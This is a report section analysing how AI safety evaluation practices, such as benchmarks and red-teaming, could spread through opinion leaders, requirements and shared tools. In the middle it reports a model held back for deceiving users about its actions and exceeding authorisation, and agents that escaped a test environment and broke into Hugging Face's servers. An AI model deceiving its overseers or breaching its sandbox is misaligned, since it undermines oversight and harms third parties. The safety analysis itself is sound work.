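Some evidence suggests that benchmark authors maintain their work. Chu and colleagues found public repositories for 87% of the benchmark papers, compared with 44% of 382 other papers on the same subjects, and the benchmark authors updated their code more often. Newer benchmarks were no better than older ones on most measures of quality, but this is a poor test of whether shared benchmarks improve, because it doesn't follow the same benchmarks over time. Chu and colleagues suspect that incentives are part of the problem, since researchers earn citations and favorable reviews for new benchmarks but not for maintaining old ones.

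Repairs of this kind can't fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. The misconceptions benchmark would need new questions and a new scoring rule, which would in effect make it a different test that users would have to adopt all over again. In the npm study, projects that already had a tool were much slower to adopt another that did the same job. If the same is true of benchmarks, a poor test that arrives first could delay the adoption of a better one for years.

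A programme should therefore ask people, preferably from outside its seeds' circle, to check a test before the seeds pass it on. Ethics researchers would be good candidates because they seldom write papers with safety specialists and are less likely to have picked up their opinion of a test from the same colleagues. Roytburg and Miller go further and propose that the two communities build benchmarks together, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly.

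## How do incentives and informal ties in AI research differ from those in a village or hospital?

People in the health trials mostly made decisions for their own households or patients, and they could usually discuss those decisions with anyone. Many engineers at AI companies don't decide when their model is released, and their employer may forbid them to describe the results of a safety test. Most of the benefit of such a test also goes to strangers. The table compares four people who might take up a practice.

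| | Villager purifying water | Doctor giving aspirin after a heart attack | Doctoral student running a safety benchmark | Company engineer red-teaming before a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The household, at once | The patient | The model's users; the student, if reviewers value the result | Mostly users and the public |
| Who bears the cost | The household | Hardly anyone | The student, in time | The team, in time; the company, if the release slips |
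| Who can decide to adopt | The household | The doctor, within the hospital's protocol | The student, unless a supervisor objects | The project team or its managers |
| Who can see it | Family and visitors | Colleagues who share the records | Anybody who reads the paper or the code | People on the project, unless the company publishes |
| Who may hear about it | Anyone | Anyone, apart from patients' details | Usually anyone | Colleagues; outsiders only as company rules allow |

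These are typical cases. A start-up with ten employees may work much more like a university group than like OpenAI.

### Who gains and who pays

A villager who purifies water protects her own children, so she already has a reason to take a neighbour's advice to do it. Doctors get no such benefit from prescribing aspirin, yet opinion leaders still persuaded them to prescribe it more. People will therefore adopt practices that mainly help others, at least when the practice takes little effort and they can see the person it helps. Leaders in the Minnesota hospitals, however, had no effect on the use of the riskier clot-dissolving drugs.

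Safety tests can be much more expensive than aspirin, and the company that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a test costs a company *C*, the chance that it prevents a serious failure is *q*, the failure would do harm worth *H*, and the company would bear a share *s* of that harm. The test is worth its cost to society if

*q* × *H* > *C*,

but it pays for the company only if

*q* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

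In a hypothetical example, a test causes a two-week delay that costs a company $1 million. The test has a 5% chance of preventing $100 million of harm, a tenth of which the company would bear through lawsuits and lost customers. The expected benefit is $5 million in total but only $0.5 million for the company, so a company seeking only profit would skip the test.

An opinion leader can change the company's estimate of *q* but cannot change *s*. If a respected engineer shows that *q* is 15%, the company's expected benefit rises to $1.5 million and the test pays for itself. But if the company has already estimated the risk correctly, the engineer has to appeal to something other than profit.

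The harm a delay does to an AI company also depends on what its rivals do. The AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI also describes its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as harmful to it for this reason. It was proposing rules that would bind its rivals too, so it had an interest in stressing the harm. Still, villagers and hospital doctors face nothing like this competition. A mother, for example, loses nothing by purifying her water before her neighbour does.

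The main obstacles for individual researchers may be a lack of time and money. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what had kept them from doing research with human participants. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while harm to their careers averaged 0.93 and effects on publication 1.0.

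These ratings may not apply to safety evaluation in general. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive. One interviewee could not afford a planned study estimated to cost $300,000, while another said computational work cost under $1,000 per paper. Time and money should therefore be smaller obstacles to running a benchmark. The low rating for careers may also be misleading, because people who thought such work would ruin their careers may have left the field or never entered it. About 71% of the respondents worked in universities, so the survey is weak evidence about company engineers.

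If red-teaming has similar barriers, seeds can help more by saving their colleagues time than by vouching for the practice. A seed who brings a working set of attacks and two free afternoons lowers the main barrier, which is time, in a way that a talk about the importance of safety doesn't.

### When nothing goes wrong

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to letting practices weaken after adopting them, because their models usually cause no visible disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. An organisation relaxes a standard, nothing bad happens, and people take this as evidence that the lower standard is safe, which makes it easier to lower the standard again.

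Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then NASA expected proof that a launch was unsafe, rather than proof that it was safe, and it went ahead with the launch.

Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI development. Competition makes safety tests look like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and its release causes no obvious harm, the company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests were good. Safety staff and product teams work separately, so warnings may not reach decision-makers. Companies also largely define, run and enforce their own tests.

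A run of releases without a serious incident is weak evidence that skipping a test is safe. Suppose skipping it creates a 2% chance of a serious incident with each release. Ten releases in a row will still pass without one 82% of the time. If the chance were 0.2%, the figure would be 98%. Ten releases without an incident are therefore only 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, but a manager might find them very reassuring.

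Barkett and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure whether any AI company's tests have become weaker. They chose three well-documented disasters (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft) and acknowledge that these can't show how often such pressures end in failure. The comparison leaves out organisations that faced the same pressures and avoided disaster. However, a review they cite found similar dynamics in 33 studies of industries such as rail, healthcare and nuclear power, so the mechanism is at least plausible.

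If they are right, adoption counts could mislead the people running a seeding programme. A company might cut its red-teaming exercise from two weeks to two days but still run it on every model it releases, so the count would stay at 100%. Skipping tests could also spread between colleagues, just as running them does. An engineer who sees the next team leave out a test without consequences learns that it is optional, much as villagers in Bangladesh lost interest in the new stoves after seeing them in their neighbours' homes.

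### A model that failed its tests

Safety tests do sometimes stop a release, as in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The Milwaukee Sun's article of the same title reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it told them about its work. The Wall Street Journal had also reported more deception than in the previous model, including cases where the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

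This shows that a safety evaluation can change a company's decision even when the cost is high. It is much weaker evidence about opinion leaders. The researchers' warnings mattered because people with the power to stop the release acted on them, and the reports contain no evidence that the testing had spread from colleague to colleague.

The timing was also unusual. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) points out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies were under new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The shelved model is therefore a poor test of the argument about eroding standards, which concerns periods without visible harm, because a company has strong reason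 to be strict just after a public failure. A better test would be whether the company is equally strict after two years without visible harm.

### Who can say yes

A researcher who wants to adopt a practice often needs someone else's consent, whereas the leaders in the Minnesota hospitals could revise treatment protocols and a trained villager could simply use the chlorine. Several people Bo and colleagues interviewed described supervisors or institutions that discouraged or undervalued research with human participants. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mainly about better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

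A student in that position may adopt a practice but hide it, so that nobody can copy it. Training the supervisor could then do more than training the student, because a supervisor's approval lets the whole group use the practice openly. But supervisors are busier and probably harder to recruit. They also do less of the hands-on work, so training a supervisor and a student as a pair might work better than training either alone.

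Junior researchers without such support found their own contacts through student communities and by emailing strangers. These informal ties could carry a safety practice between universities, and many of them would not appear in a map of co-authors. The ties are less useful for getting permission to adopt the practice, since a friend at another university can't overrule a supervisor.

Company rules can help a programme. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's safeguards for models its own staff use. When a company makes a test part of its process, every team has to run it, and opinion leaders mainly affect how well teams do so. For example, a seed could show colleagues how to look for faults the standard test misses, or persuade them to report a worrying result they could have explained away.

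### What colleagues can see

Villagers could see a new stove in a neighbour's kitchen, but much of the safety testing at AI companies is invisible to outsiders. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, four of whom worked in industry. Those four preferred internal red-teaming and user logs to published benchmarks, and the internal methods had to inform real company decisions. One described these methods as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". Li and colleagues add that companies rarely share such methods or let outsiders examine them.

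Invisible use also discourages the people who build benchmarks. One developer had planned to keep improving his benchmark but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone had adopted it. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. A programme could help by asking its seeds to tell developers when they use a benchmark and what problems they had with it. This would take a few minutes and reveal nothing about an unreleased model.

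These five developers worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, and people who test for biological weapons may behave differently. Li and colleagues concede that the developers may also have wanted to appear competent. Saying that their employers had better methods than the published ones would have made them look good.

Hidden adoption slows the spread of a practice more when people wait for several colleagues to go first. Suppose a researcher has two contacts who red-team their models, and she has an independent 50% chance of finding out about each. If she needs only one example before she adopts the practice, she has a 75% chance of seeing enough. If she needs two, the chance falls to 25%, even though both contacts already red-team their models.

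Reporting that a test took place may not help others much either. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees complained that red-teaming reports often give too little detail about how the attacks succeeded for anyone to reproduce them. A colleague who reads such a report learns that red-teaming is normal but not how to do it.

Companies have even more control over news of failures. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Some news still leaks. Beaumont notes that the Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had held back its model, so engineers at other companies may have learned from a newspaper that a rival's safety tests had stopped a release. That is a strong example for anyone trying to persuade a manager, but a newspaper can't answer the engineers'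 questions about how the tests worked.

### Talking to outsiders

Opinion leaders in the HIV trials had to talk to their friends, and the more they talked the better. In an AI company, an employee may lose their job for talking to the wrong person. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, but the company and the researchers disagree about why.

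OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and its statement gave no further details.

Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

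*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, gives the researchers' side in more detail. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and the letter says OpenAI was still developing its internal policies at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

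OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say employees could not know what was allowed. The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. Each side has an interest in its own version, and OpenAI may have had evidence it could not publish without exposing the information it wanted to protect.

A seeding programme has a problem whichever account is right, because its seeds will act on what they think is safe to say. The three researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, and the researchers are parties to the dispute, but engineers who read about the dismissals may plausibly have become more careful with outsiders. That would hinder the spread of red-teaming more than that of benchmarks, because learning red-teaming depends more on frank conversations.

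Some of this secrecy would exist even in a company that wanted to share everything. A doctor can explain how she uses a drug without identifying a patient, but an engineer who explains how an attack succeeded may hand it to criminals or expose a weakness in a model already in use. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, not to drop confidentiality. A seeding programme would likewise need written permission from each employer before it started, with examples of what seeds may discuss.

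### What moves between employers

Some features of AI research should help a practice spread faster than it would between villages or hospitals. People change jobs, researchers post papers before peer review, programmers share code, and employers hire people for their reputation. The evidence that these features help spread safety practices is mostly anecdotal.

The three dismissed researchers all made such job changes. Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, and later evaluated alignment at OpenAI. Researchers who change jobs can take a skill to a new employer, as programmers took familiar tools to new projects on GitHub.

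Three careers can't show how common such moves are or whether the new colleagues changed their methods. The companies also hired these people to work on safety, so they already wanted more of it. Confidentiality further limits what people can take with them. A red-teamer who changes jobs can share her sense of where models tend to fail, but that skill spreads slowly. She may have to leave behind her former employer's attack prompts, test code and results, which new colleagues could have copied quickly.

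Papers can spread ideas between companies without anyone changing jobs. Before joining OpenAI, the three researchers started a position paper with people from across the industry on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. Two of the three were its lead authors. Engineers at rival companies can read such a paper as soon as it is posted as a preprint, before peer review, but it can include only what every author's employer is willing to make public.

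Shared code also lets people run the test. This works best for benchmarks, although their code often needs repairs first. But the industry developers in Li and colleagues' study relied on user logs, which contain private conversations, so a rival could not use the same test even if the company published the script.

Reputation can encourage or discourage a practice. Safety benchmarks by prominent researchers attract more citations, though perhaps because the benchmarks are better. But some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees avoided research with human participants because it had little prestige in their communities. One, who wanted to be accepted as a theorist, feared that such studies would make this harder. A respected seed could make a practice seem less second-rate, but the low average rating for career harm suggests that this would help only a minority.

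A seed's employer may matter as much as their personal standing. One interviewee suspected that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against work from traditional universities. Another worried that people trust research from AI companies too readily because they assume these companies have the best scientists. If both are right, a seed from a large company would be more persuasive than one from a traditional university, even when recommending a test that makes the company's own models look good.

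Hiring can spread a practice without persuading anyone. If a company recruits three people who already red-team their models, the share of its staff who do so rises even though no existing employee has changed their habits. Hiring also gives students a reason to learn the practice if they think employers will reward it. OpenAI's decision to hire Korbak, Wang and Balesni would have encouraged students to do so, and its decision to dismiss the three may have discouraged them.

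A team can also lose its seed when that person changes jobs. Suppose each trained person has a 20% chance of leaving within a year. A laboratory with one seed then has a 20% chance of losing it that year, while a laboratory with two has a 4% chance of losing both if they decide independently. Colleagues often leave together, as these three did, so the advantage of a second seed is smaller than this.

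## Would requirements and shared tools do more than opinion leaders?

Opinion leaders persuade people one at a time. A conference can make a practice a condition of publishing, a legislature can make it a legal duty, and a programmer can write software that makes it easier for everyone. Some of these measures have coincided with much larger changes than the 7 to 11 percentage points typical of opinion leaders in hospitals. But most of the evidence comes only from comparing a conference or journal before and after a change. The one randomised trial described here that involved human researchers found no effect.

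### Code and checklists at NeurIPS

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced two policies to make results easier to reproduce. Authors had to complete a checklist about their methods when they submitted a paper, and again for the final version. The conference also said it would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

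It is unclear how much of that rise the rules caused. ICML, another large conference, had reached 67% earlier the same year, after it began to encourage code. So either mild encouragement works well or code sharing was growing anyway. The rates may also overstate how much code was shared. Authors said they had provided code with about 40% of NeurIPS submissions, but reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those.

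Data covering a longer period suggest that checklists made little difference. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the rise began years before the first checklist. At NeurIPS, the share rose by an average of 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 afterwards. Across seven kinds of information at five conferences, the trend improved after the new rules in only 15 of 35 cases.

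However, this test would miss a sudden jump. If code sharing rose by 5 points every year, except for a 20-point jump when the checklist was introduced, the trends before and after would be identical. The 2019 figures could reflect such a jump. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge also found in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) that authors at language-processing conferences reported more about their experiments after a checklist was introduced in 2020.

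The clearest exception in Coakley and colleagues' data is reporting of the hardware used. At NeurIPS, it rose by 0.81 points a year before the checklist and by 11.74 points a year afterwards. Authors can supply this information in one sentence, so a reminder may be all they need. A checklist might likewise get researchers to state which safety benchmark they ran, but would probably do less to make them run one.

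Links to code also overstate how much code is available. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, tried to download the code and found training or test code for 38% of NeurIPS papers from 2021, 51% from 2024 and 49% from 2025. Some older links may have worked when the papers came out, but that can't explain much of the shortfall for recent papers. A conference that counted statements about safety tests would face the same problem.

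### A paragraph about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its broader impact, including possible harm to society. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed all 1,898 accepted papers and found that about 90% made some attempt to do so, far more than any seeding programme could expect in a year. The other 10% in effect opted out, which the rules allowed for work without foreseeable applications. Opt-outs ranged from 25% of theory papers to 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

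Most of the statements were short, with an average length of 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Authors used words related to "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 times for words related to "negative". Word counts are a crude measure of how honestly authors discuss harm, but authors had a reason to play it down because reviewers were deciding whether to accept their work.

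Some authors did think carefully about the harm their work could do, and better guidance might have helped others. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes earlier research that found authors were confused about how reviewers would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow. After one year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a question about harm on its checklist.

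Authors can answer that question with a "No". *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, explains that it mentioned a benefit to society but "did not address any negative societal impacts". This answer is honest, and possibly sensible for a statistics paper, but the rule only requires authors to say whether they considered harm. A similar question about safety evaluation would show who had tested their models but would not require anyone to test them.

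### Why two studies of badges disagree

Journals can also reward a practice. From January 2014, *Psychological Science* offered badges to authors who put their data in a public archive. Kidwell and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, found that the share of the journal's articles reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015, while the share at comparison journals stayed low. Data from articles with badges were also more likely to be available, correct and complete than data that authors called open without earning a badge.

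A randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* did not reproduce this success. According to the review *Incentivising research data sharing*, offering authors a badge did not motivate them to share their data, and sharing was low in both groups.

The simplest explanation is that something other than badges caused much of the rise at *Psychological Science*. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* cites a critic, Hilda Bastian, who pointed out that the journal introduced four other measures the same year. The comparison journals rule out a field-wide trend, but not the effects of these measures. Authors who already planned to share their data may also have sent their papers to the journal because it offered badges. Randomisation within one journal removes both problems.

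The settings differed too. Psychologists were in the middle of a debate about unreliable findings, whereas medical researchers often hold confidential patient records. As *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* explains, the journal already required every research article to include a statement on data sharing, so a badge may have added little. The same paper notes that the rise at *Psychological Science* stopped in 2016, and that badges at the journal *Biostatistics* were associated with an increase of only 7.6% in data sharing and none in code sharing. Badges may therefore work where researchers already want to change, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about crediting them with the whole 36-point rise. The 2019 rise at NeurIPS calls for the same caution because it has no proper comparison group.

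### What the law requires of AI companies

Legal duties apply to companies whatever their engineers think of safety evaluation. The most direct is Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The evaluation must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or meet its three chapters in another way.

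California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises that law and two newer ones on auditors, which the governor signed in September 2026.

| Rule | Duty relevant to safety evaluation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate and red-team models with systemic risk, and reduce the risks | The EU could enforce it from 2 August |
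| EU code of practice | Give named roles responsibility for risk, with enough staff, money and computing power | Voluntary, but companies must otherwise show compliance in another way |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical incidents | In force |
| California SB 813 | None; a company may choose an audit by a state-approved organisation, which a court can later take into account | State to set criteria for auditors by 1 May 2027 |
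| California AB 1405 | None for developers; AI auditors must register and meet standards of independence | Starts in 2029 |

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text as SB 53, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law. All three laws let companies decide most of what they test and how. Moses points out that California has no rule that sets a standard for models to meet before release or requires companies to accept an audit. In September the state's governor asked agencies for recommendations, due in mid-November, on compulsory independent checks.

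The EU has stronger powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test models itself and ask for corrections. It can also restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But it may struggle to use these powers widely, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that companies still largely decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing.

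It is too early to tell whether these laws have led to more testing. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. SB 53 may have changed little at the most careful companies, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the law's text as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026). The law's stated aim was to make their reports more consistent and complete. The gain should therefore be largest at the companies that were doing least. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. If it finds such tests in 2027 for their models covered by the EU rules, that would be early evidence that enforcement works.

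The early evidence from smaller developers is discouraging. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face that name the Act. In 1,128 of them (81%), the mention was mainly a short statement about who was responsible for compliance rather than how they complied. The count covers only English text, and a developer can comply without naming the Act. Still, the statements closely resemble the generic warnings in many model cards.

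### Software that makes testing cheaper

A requirement attaches consequences to not testing, while shared software makes testing easier and can spread without anyone's permission. The best-known example of such software is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) released for free in May 2024 to encourage "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations".

Inspect provides the parts common to most evaluations. A researcher chooses a model and a test, and the software runs each step, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs. It can also confine an AI agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can run code without damaging anything else. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

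Shared software saves more time as more laboratories use it. Suppose 50 laboratories each run 20 benchmarks, and each benchmark takes two hours to get working, about the average in the earlier test of 31 safety benchmarks. Working separately, the laboratories would spend 2,000 hours. If volunteers instead spend ten hours adapting each benchmark to shared software, and each laboratory spends eight hours learning to use it, the total is 600 hours. Adding another benchmark then takes ten hours instead of 100. The laboratories also run the same version, so their scores are easier to compare, although a mistake in that version will affect all of them.

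More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, though that doesn't show how many people use it. Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. These examples come from the institute that made Inspect. Still, Apollo's decision is notable because developers on npm rarely replaced a tool they already had with a competing one.

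Apollo and METR exist to test AI systems, so nobody had to persuade them that testing matters. Inspect changed how they did the testing. Saving two hours may make no difference to a researcher who sees no point in safety evaluation. But for the many who approve of it and lack time, good software could do more than a respected colleague's recommendation. Software and recommendations also work well together, because a seed no longer has to repair a test before showing it to anyone.

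### Can AI agents test by default?

AI agents now write much of the code at AI companies, so a laboratory could also spread a safety test by instructing all its agents to run it whenever they change a model. The practice would reach every project at once, and no engineer would have to form a new habit.

An experiment with teams of AI agents suggests that such instructions can work, but that their form matters a great deal. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked teams of one manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had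 sepsis.

The safety score was the share of sepsis patients whom the software chose to treat. Teams usually did worse than a single agent. The researchers tried several remedies on five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one, the manager made a programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change anybody's code. In another, the manager wrote a document listing the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

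| Change to the team | Gain in safety score (percentage points) | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Both | 32 | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |

Having a lead meant catching about seven more of the 28 sepsis patients. The two remedies seem to have worked in different ways. Teams with a lead were more likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. The document hardly changed how often teams tested, and Srinivasan and colleagues suspect that it made each agent more cautious. These explanations are less certain than the gains, because the researchers assigned the remedies at random but only observed which teams tested.

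Neither telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents. The cause seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. A laboratory that adds "make sure the system is safe" to every agent's instructions may therefore gain much less than one that gives the job to a single agent.

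The averages also combine very different results across models. The safety lead raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, but made no real difference with Claude Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles, the lead and the document each helped inconsistently, and using both was the most reliable. A higher score isn't always better, since software that treats every patient would score 100% but cost four times the budget. The agents were also building medical and news software, not testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

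The experiment is at most suggestive for human teams. It also did not test an opinion leader, because the safety lead's influence came from its appointment and its power to change other agents' work. The safety lead was more like the people whom companies must make responsible for risk under the EU code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides that responsibility into four parts: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance.

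A default could replace persuasion for routine benchmarks, which researchers skip mainly because they forget or lack the time. But somebody has to choose the test, add it to the agents' instructions and keep it there when it slows the work down. Somebody also has to read the results and decide what to do about them.

### When a rule needs an opinion leader

The measured effects differ so much in design that their sizes are a poor guide to which approach works best.

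| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion leaders in hospitals, on top of other help | Median gain of 7.1 points | Randomly assigned hospitals with the same help |
| NeurIPS checklist and code policy | Papers with code rose from under 50% to 74.4% | The previous year |
| NeurIPS impact statements | About 90% of papers made an attempt | None |
| Badges at *Psychological Science* | Open data rose from under 3% to 39% | Earlier years and other journals |
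| Badges at *BMJ Open* | No gain | Randomly assigned authors |
| Safety lead in teams of AI agents | Gain of 26 points in safety score | Teams without a lead |

A requirement is probably better for getting many researchers to do something simple and easy to check. In one year, no plausible number of seeds could have persuaded 90% of NeurIPS authors to write about harm. Opinion leaders are more useful where people can satisfy a rule without doing the work well, as with the two-word impact statements and the brief mentions of the AI Act. Reviewers can't easily tell a careful red-teaming exercise from a careless one, but a colleague who has run several of these exercises can show a team how to choose attacks, how long to keep trying and how to report what worked.

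There is some evidence that personal help adds to written instructions. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 papers. It succeeded for 85% of the papers whose authors helped, but for only 4% of those whose authors didn't reply. Authors with sound results were probably more willing to help, which would make the true effect smaller. But papers and rules often leave out details that a person can explain in a few minutes.

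A seed who offers help will find more people willing to listen after a conference announces that it will require safety results next year, because researchers then have a reason to learn. Without any requirement, the seed must first convince them that the test is worth their time. A seed can also do harm by teaching colleagues to do the bare minimum, so a programme should train its seeds on good and bad examples of compliance.

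Opinion leaders add little when a rule names an exact test and software runs it automatically. The people worth persuading are then those who write the rule or maintain the software. The NeurIPS programme chairs drafted the conference's code policy, which then applied to 6,743 submissions. A seeding programme with ten places might give one or two to conference organisers or the maintainers of a tool like Inspect, even if few researchers would name these people as friends.

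## What gain should a seeding programme among machine learning researchers expect, and how could it be tested?

If a programme trained someone in each of 100 machine learning teams, about six more teams would probably run a safety benchmark within a year than without it. This figure is a judgement based mainly on hospital trials, because nobody appears to have published a trial that trained a few AI researchers in safety evaluation and measured whether their colleagues took it up. Such a trial could measure the gain directly, but it would need well over a hundred research groups.

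### The search for an existing trial

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the widest review of how companies handle the risks of AI, collected 161 studies of people who build AI products, using search terms that included "safety" and "red teaming". Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review excludes studies that covered only university researchers and anything published after August 2025, and companies may have run trials they never published.

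Researchers have seldom tested whether tools for responsible AI change what developers do. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 such tools, including checklists, workshop guides and software. Most of the evaluations measured whether people found a tool easy to use. Only four publications directly discussed whether a tool worked, and none of the methods the review lists is a randomised trial.

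One small pilot did recruit ordinary machine learning researchers. Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 randomly selected authors from three leading conferences to rate introductory readings on AI safety. Participants preferred technical pieces aimed at their field, most of them written by machine learning researchers. This hints at whom to recruit as seeds, but the pilot measured only opinions of the readings, not what participants did afterwards. In the online discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, one commenter suspected that researchers judge such arguments largely by the status of the person making them. Another agreed but doubted that the team had the time, money or access to researchers to test this.

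The closest precedent is a trial in university laboratories in other sciences. Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, randomly assigned 34 laboratories with 184 participating members either to training on authorship and data management or to surveys alone. Two trainers visited each laboratory in the training group twice. A graduate student there volunteered as a "peer mentor", chose a current project to discuss and helped lead the conversation.

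About four months later, members of the trained laboratories reported more respectful discussion and a better understanding of why such policies matter. They were also much more likely to report that their laboratory had an authorship policy, but no more likely to report a data management policy. The trial shows that researchers will agree to have their laboratories randomised. It provides little evidence about seeding, because the trainers taught everyone directly, the mentors were volunteers rather than people chosen for their influence, and all the outcomes came from surveys.

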